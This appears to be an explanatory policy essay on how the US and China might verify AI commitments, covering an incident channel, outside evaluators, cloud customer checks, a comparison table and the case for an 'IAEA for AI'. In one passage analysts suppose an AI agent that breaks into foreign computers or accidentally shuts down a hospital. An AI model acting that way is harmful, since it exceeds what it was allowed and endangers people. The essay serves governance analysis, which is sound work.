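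Trump's statements don't make clear how far he would go. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations.

The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News. Neither government seems to have published an account of it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

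The two governments also left much about the incident channel undecided when they announced it, including which incidents would justify using it and what each side would disclose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. He says both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

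An incident report would be a very small declaration that the other country could sometimes check. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese network, Chinese engineers might find traces of the break-in whether or not Washington reported it. Over time, each government could learn how honest the other's reports were. But incident reports would give little direct help in finding secret training runs, because a run that went as planned would cause no incident.

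American companies have also made promises to their own government and the public. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. Earlier that month, according to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Those evaluators could learn what satellite images would not reveal, such as whether a company had trained an unannounced model. But these promises don't bind Chinese developers, and China has little reason to rely on evaluators whom American companies invite.

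Abiri suggests in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) that the US and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Agreed requirements would let evaluators in both countries check the same things. But these requirements would not cover a model that a state trained in secret and never released.

### What can start without a treaty?

Governments and researchers could begin collecting outside information before anyone negotiates an agreement. They would need the other side's consent mainly to check what they found.

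| Measure | Who could start it alone | What would need another state's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Public database of chips, data centres and models | Researchers | Official declarations to compare with it |
| Supplier reports on chip sales | Governments of the countries where the suppliers are based | Access to the buyers' sites |
| Checks on cloud customers | Each government, for companies under its laws | Foreign providers' customer records |
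| National intelligence | Any government with the means | A promise not to conceal sites or interfere with monitoring |
| Checks on what a data centre computes | A company that volunteers | Instruments and inspectors in everyone else's data centres |

The United States has already acted alone on cloud services. AsiaOne reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department took steps to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. To comply, cloud companies will presumably have to collect more information about their customers, which a verifier could also use.

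However, these restrictions are a poor start for cooperation because Washington's aim is to keep advanced chips from China. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. If the United States later used the same data to accuse China of hiding a cluster, Beijing could plausibly say that Washington had collected the evidence for its own economic advantage. Russia has made a similar complaint about the IAEA, but China's would have better grounds because no neutral Secretariat would have examined the evidence.

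If outsiders have no right of access, a government can also refuse to answer their questions. Suppose American analysts think a building in Inner Mongolia is an undeclared AI data centre, and China says it is a weather-forecasting centre. The analysts can buy more images and look for records of deliveries, but they cannot go inside, and no agreement obliges China to explain further. The analysts could still ask China privately before accusing it, as the IAEA does with states. The new US–China channel might suit such questions if both governments agreed to extend it beyond incidents.

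### An "IAEA for AI"?

Supporters of an international verification body can point to the IAEA's finding that the Iraqi documents were forged. Other governments had good reason to believe the finding because it contradicted the United States, one of the agency's most powerful members. An AI body with its own analysts could give countries outside the US–China rivalry a similar alternative to either side's claims. It could also protect companies' data under a single set of rules and give an accused state a regular procedure for answering. Triolo thinks even the incident channel will last only if the two sides protect sensitive information well.

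China would probably prefer such a body to belong to the United Nations. Its foreign ministry wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Trump's opposition to "globalist" regulation makes American support unlikely for now. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations said the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow, VOA reports.

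Another objection is that an AI body could take too long to gain powers comparable to the IAEA's. The IAEA was 40 years old when its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol. Even if an AI body took only ten years, a quarter as long, the technology it was designed to verify would have changed greatly by then. The body would also be a very attractive target for spies, since it would hold sensitive information about every major developer. Its mandate would be hard to write while governments disagree about what it should prevent.

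A smaller organisation might be more realistic. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, created a joint agency in 1991. Inspectors from each country check the other's facilities, and the IAEA also applies safeguards in both. Each country had a strong interest in catching the other cheating, and they did not have to wait for a worldwide agreement. But their governments had already decided to end their nuclear rivalry, whereas Bessent says the United States and China will keep competing for supremacy in AI.

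The case for a full international body is therefore weak until the United States and China agree to let someone check them. Before then, such a body could analyse public information, but a university or non-profit could do the same at much lower cost. If the two countries did reach an agreement, an international body would become far more useful, because other countries would want better evidence of compliance than the two governments' word.
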